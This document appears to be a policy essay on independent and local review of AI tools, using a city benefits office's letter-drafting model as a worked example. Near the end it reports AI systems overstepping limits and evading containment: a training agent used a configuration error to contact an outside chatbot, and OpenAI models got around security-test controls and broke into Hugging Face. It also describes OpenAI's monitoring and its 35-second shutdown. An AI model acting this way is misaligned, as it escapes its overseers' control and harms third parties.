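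Bills in Congress would add outside reviewers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organizations to test models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not start until June 2028.

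Nothing in that account of the bills would make a city test its own use of a model. The three kinds of review compare roughly as follows:

| Who reviews | What they can examine | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through internal gates | The model, its training and its behavior across many tests | The next stage of development or release |
| Government evaluators, under the SAFE AI Act draft | The model inside the company, against federal standards | Release of a dangerous model |
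| A local review body, under the hospital model | The finished tool with local records, rules and staff | Use at that institution |

The local body has the least power over the model and also needs the least. If a city refuses a letter-writing tool, everyone else can still use the model behind it, so the city can reasonably be strict about a fault that matters only to its residents.

### A city office that wants help with its letters

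Suppose a city benefits office sends 4,000 letters a month about rent assistance, including 800 denials. A caseworker makes each decision and writes to the applicant. The office wants a language model to read the case file and draft the letter. If the letter gives the wrong reason, the applicant may spend a week collecting documents that don't help. If it gives the wrong deadline, she may lose her chance to appeal.

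At intake, a review body would first ask whether the office needs a language model at all. A form letter with blanks for the amount and date would be enough for many approvals. For denials, the body would ask where the stated reason comes from. If the model receives only the file and the word "denied", it may produce a plausible reason that the caseworker never had. The body could require caseworkers to record their reason before they see a draft. It could also have ordinary software insert the deadline and instructions for appealing, since a model has nothing useful to add to them.

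The body should include caseworkers, a lawyer, someone from IT security, and someone from outside the office, such as a legal aid lawyer who represents applicants. Michigan's committee has no patient members, so it is not a good model for outside representation.

For the local test, the office would run the model on closed cases and have two experienced caseworkers check each draft against the file. The old letters can't serve as the answer key because some were wrong. Cases that applicants won on appeal are particularly useful, since a hearing officer has already worked out what the file supported.

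A random sample of 300 letters would contain only about 60 denials. If none of those gave a wrong reason, the error rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, or up to 40 faulty denials a month. If the office instead chose 200 denials and 100 approvals, and again found no wrong reasons among the denials, the limit would fall to 1.5%, or 12 a month. Reviewing either sample takes 150 hours, at 15 minutes per letter for each caseworker.

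The office could then run the tool silently for two weeks, while caseworkers write their own letters as usual. This might reveal problems that don't show up in closed files, such as documents an applicant has sent but nobody has scanned.

**Pilot.** Next, ten caseworkers would edit and send real drafts. The office should add a few invented cases with planted errors, because clinicians who check drafts miss many errors and there is no obvious reason to expect caseworkers to do better. It could also choose at random which cases get a draft and compare the results. An IRB would probably never review this pilot. Even if the pilot counted as research, it might be exempt under section 46.104 of the Common Rule, which exempts many federally supported studies of public benefit programs.

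The number of appeals is a bad measure of success. Appeals might fall because clearer letters helped applicants understand correct decisions, or because confusing letters made them give up. The office could find out which by phoning 100 people who had been denied and asking them why they were turned down and how long they had to appeal.

If the pilot goes well, the body would approve a named version of the model for launch, but only for particular kinds of letter. It might exclude letters that accuse someone of fraud and letters in untested languages. It would also name the person responsible and write down what would make the office stop using the model.

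An office that uses a language model tool to write letters could have staff check 50 letters a week and pause the tool if at least two had serious errors. If 5% of letters had such errors, the chance of a pause in any given week would be about 72%. At an error rate of 1%, it would still be about 9%, or roughly one pause every 11 weeks. The office would have to decide whether the faster warning was worth that many interruptions. It would also need enough caseworkers who could still write letters without the tool.

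**Incident reporting.** The office would keep each AI draft and record which letters were based on one, so that it could trace those letters later. VHA could not do this with its chat tools. Phone staff, hearing officers and legal aid groups would need a simple way to report a bad letter. If one denial gave the wrong reason because of a misread code, the office could search for every letter with the same code, send corrections and restart the time limit for appeals.

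### What a hospital has that the office lacks

A doctor who signs a bad discharge summary may have to answer to a licensing board. Many caseworkers have no license, and a supervisor with a backlog may see careful checking as slowness. The office could give caseworkers a written right to reject any draft and keep acceptance rates out of their performance reviews, but neither is as strong a safeguard as an outside profession with its own standards.

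Hospitals also keep better records of what happens to people afterward. If a patient returns with an allergic reaction, the hospital may at least have a record of the visit, even if nobody connects it with the summary. The benefits office knows which applicants appealed, but those who gave up and lost their apartments may not appear in its files, so the phone calls should continue after the pilot.

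The threat of a malpractice suit gives a hospital a financial reason to prevent serious errors. An applicant who wrongly loses two months' rent would have trouble finding a lawyer to sue over such a small sum. Her main remedy is the appeal, which a bad letter may have caused her to miss. The city could partly make up for this by reopening any case with a materially wrong letter and paying what it owed, without making the applicant prove who was at fault.

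Accreditation could be easier to copy. A state agency that pays for rent assistance could require local review as a condition of funding, much as Medicare gives hospitals a reason to seek accreditation. The ESR shows that control over funding can get busy people to take part, at least when the process takes little work.

The last advantage, a habit of reporting mistakes, is real but easy to overestimate, since even VHA's heavily used incident system had no reports that mentioned AI. A benefits office would start with less practice and perhaps more fear of discipline, so a promise not to punish honest, self-reported errors would matter even more there.

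The office is less prepared than a hospital to run a review body, but it may need one more, since fewer other people and institutions are likely to catch a mistake.

### Central review for the parts that sites share

If 50 benefits offices bought the same product, each of them could spend 150 hours reading letters and learn much the same thing. The single-IRB rule, section 46.114 of the Common Rule, avoids this kind of repetition in most federally funded multi-site studies by having one board review the study for every US site. The funding agency chooses the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. Exceptions include studies for which state or tribal law requires another review.

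The other institutions still have work to do under the rule. They sign agreements that set out who is responsible for what. A hospital typically checks its own researchers' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and tells the central board about relevant state law and local conditions.

AI review could be divided the same way. A central body, like the assurance labs proposed for hospitals, would test the letter-writing product, and each office would check its own data connection, denial codes, languages and staffing. An office could refuse a product that had passed the central tests, but could not adopt one that had failed.

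IRB review is an inexact precedent because every site in a study is supposed to follow the reviewed protocol in the same way, while two offices may give the same software different instructions and data. Local reviewers should therefore do a larger share of the work than they do for most studies.

Central review also concentrates mistakes. Suppose a central laboratory has a 70% chance of finding a particular fault, and each of the 50 offices, working alone, has only a 10% chance. If the offices' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

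$$1 - 0.90^{50} \approx 0.995$$

which is better than the laboratory does. But on average only five offices would find the fault, and the other 45 would keep sending bad letters unless those five told them. In practice the offices' chances wouldn't be independent either, since many of them would use similar tests and miss the same things. A central body that also collected incident reports could combine its own skill with the number of people watching at the sites.

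### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Most members of the benefits office's review body would work for the city, and the manager who wants the tool may have a say in their promotions. Stanford had a milder version of this conflict of interest when its own staff measured ChatEHR's errors. Adding outside reviewers helps, but only if they have enough access to judge the tool.

Outside evaluators can be limited by how much access a company gives them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published two months later, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able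 to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot, but the company still decides what to grant. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want independent audits to be mandatory. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given developers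 of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The IRB's veto is probably the most useful protection to copy in local review. Stanford's institute can fund a project against the ESR's advice, and OpenAI's leaders can reject advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but a hospital's officials cannot approve a study that its IRB has turned down. A city could give its review body the same power by ordinance. The veto would do little if members were afraid to use it, so they would also need fixed terms, a budget that the deploying office doesn't control, and a duty to publish their reasons.

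Vendors can also withhold information from reviewers. A local test partly solves this problem, because the city can count incorrect letters without knowing what data the model learned from. The city still needs the version number, advance notice of changes, and the drafts. One city may not have the bargaining power to get these, but 50 offices that buy together might.

A sample of letters will not reveal a rare fault that the vendor already knows about. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want mandatory incident reporting and more transparency from the largest developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Local bodies would know better what to test for if they could see the reports relevant to their tools. The sponsors also call their proposal a floor for the states, so states could require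 local review as well.

### Fast updates and agents that act alone

If a vendor updates its model every few weeks, a committee that meets monthly, as Michigan's does, could spend all its time approving changes and still fall behind.

The committee doesn't have to meet about every change. The benefits office could rerun its 300 test cases on each new version, as Stanford does with its automations, and have software check amounts and denial codes against the files. Caseworkers would read a sample of the drafts to check everything else. The committee could agree in advance that a new version may go live if it is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin, and meet only when a version fails that test. This resembles Calo's fast track, except that changes would qualify based on results on the office's own cases rather than on the vendor's good intentions. It works only if the vendor keeps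 the old version available until the new one is approved, which the contract should require.

Hospital-style review is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without asking a person at each step. The clinician check is unreliable even for drafts, and an agent that updates case records and sends its own letters would have no equivalent check.

Developers already face this problem on a larger scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, and says that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). It relies instead on limiting what agents can reach, monitoring what they do and being able to stop them.

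An incident on September 20 tested those methods. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job until two and a half hours after that. The company has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. That is much faster than most institutions could manage, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before the order, and most of the September delay came after a person had started checking. OpenAI now also pauses work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

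A benefits agent that sent one letter a second could send 9,000 in two and a half hours, more than the office normally sends in two months. So the review body should ask how much the agent can do before anyone reacts. It could cap the agent at 200 letters a day, about the office's normal volume, and hold each batch overnight while software checks the amounts and codes against the case records. It could also bar the agent from closing cases or cutting off payments, since those actions may hurt people before anyone can reverse them. These limits would slow the agent, but rent assistance letters can usually wait overnight.

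### Harm outside the institution

A review body will tend to notice burdens on its own institution. Suppose the new letters are confusing, and applicants take them to legal aid offices and libraries for help. The benefits office might record shorter calls and fewer appeals while other organizations did the extra work. A legal aid lawyer on the body would probably notice this. The body could also require a short statement, like the ESR's, about who outside the office might be burdened, and check it against what those groups report six months later.

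Local review cannot prevent some harms. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls on a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not represented on any body that could have refused the test, and a city that later bought a letter-writing tool from OpenAI could not have prevented the break-in by testing its own letters. Preventing that kind of harm requires strict gates at the developer and a government able to enforce them. The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving a company in Hugging Face's position a claim even if it had never agreed to use the model.
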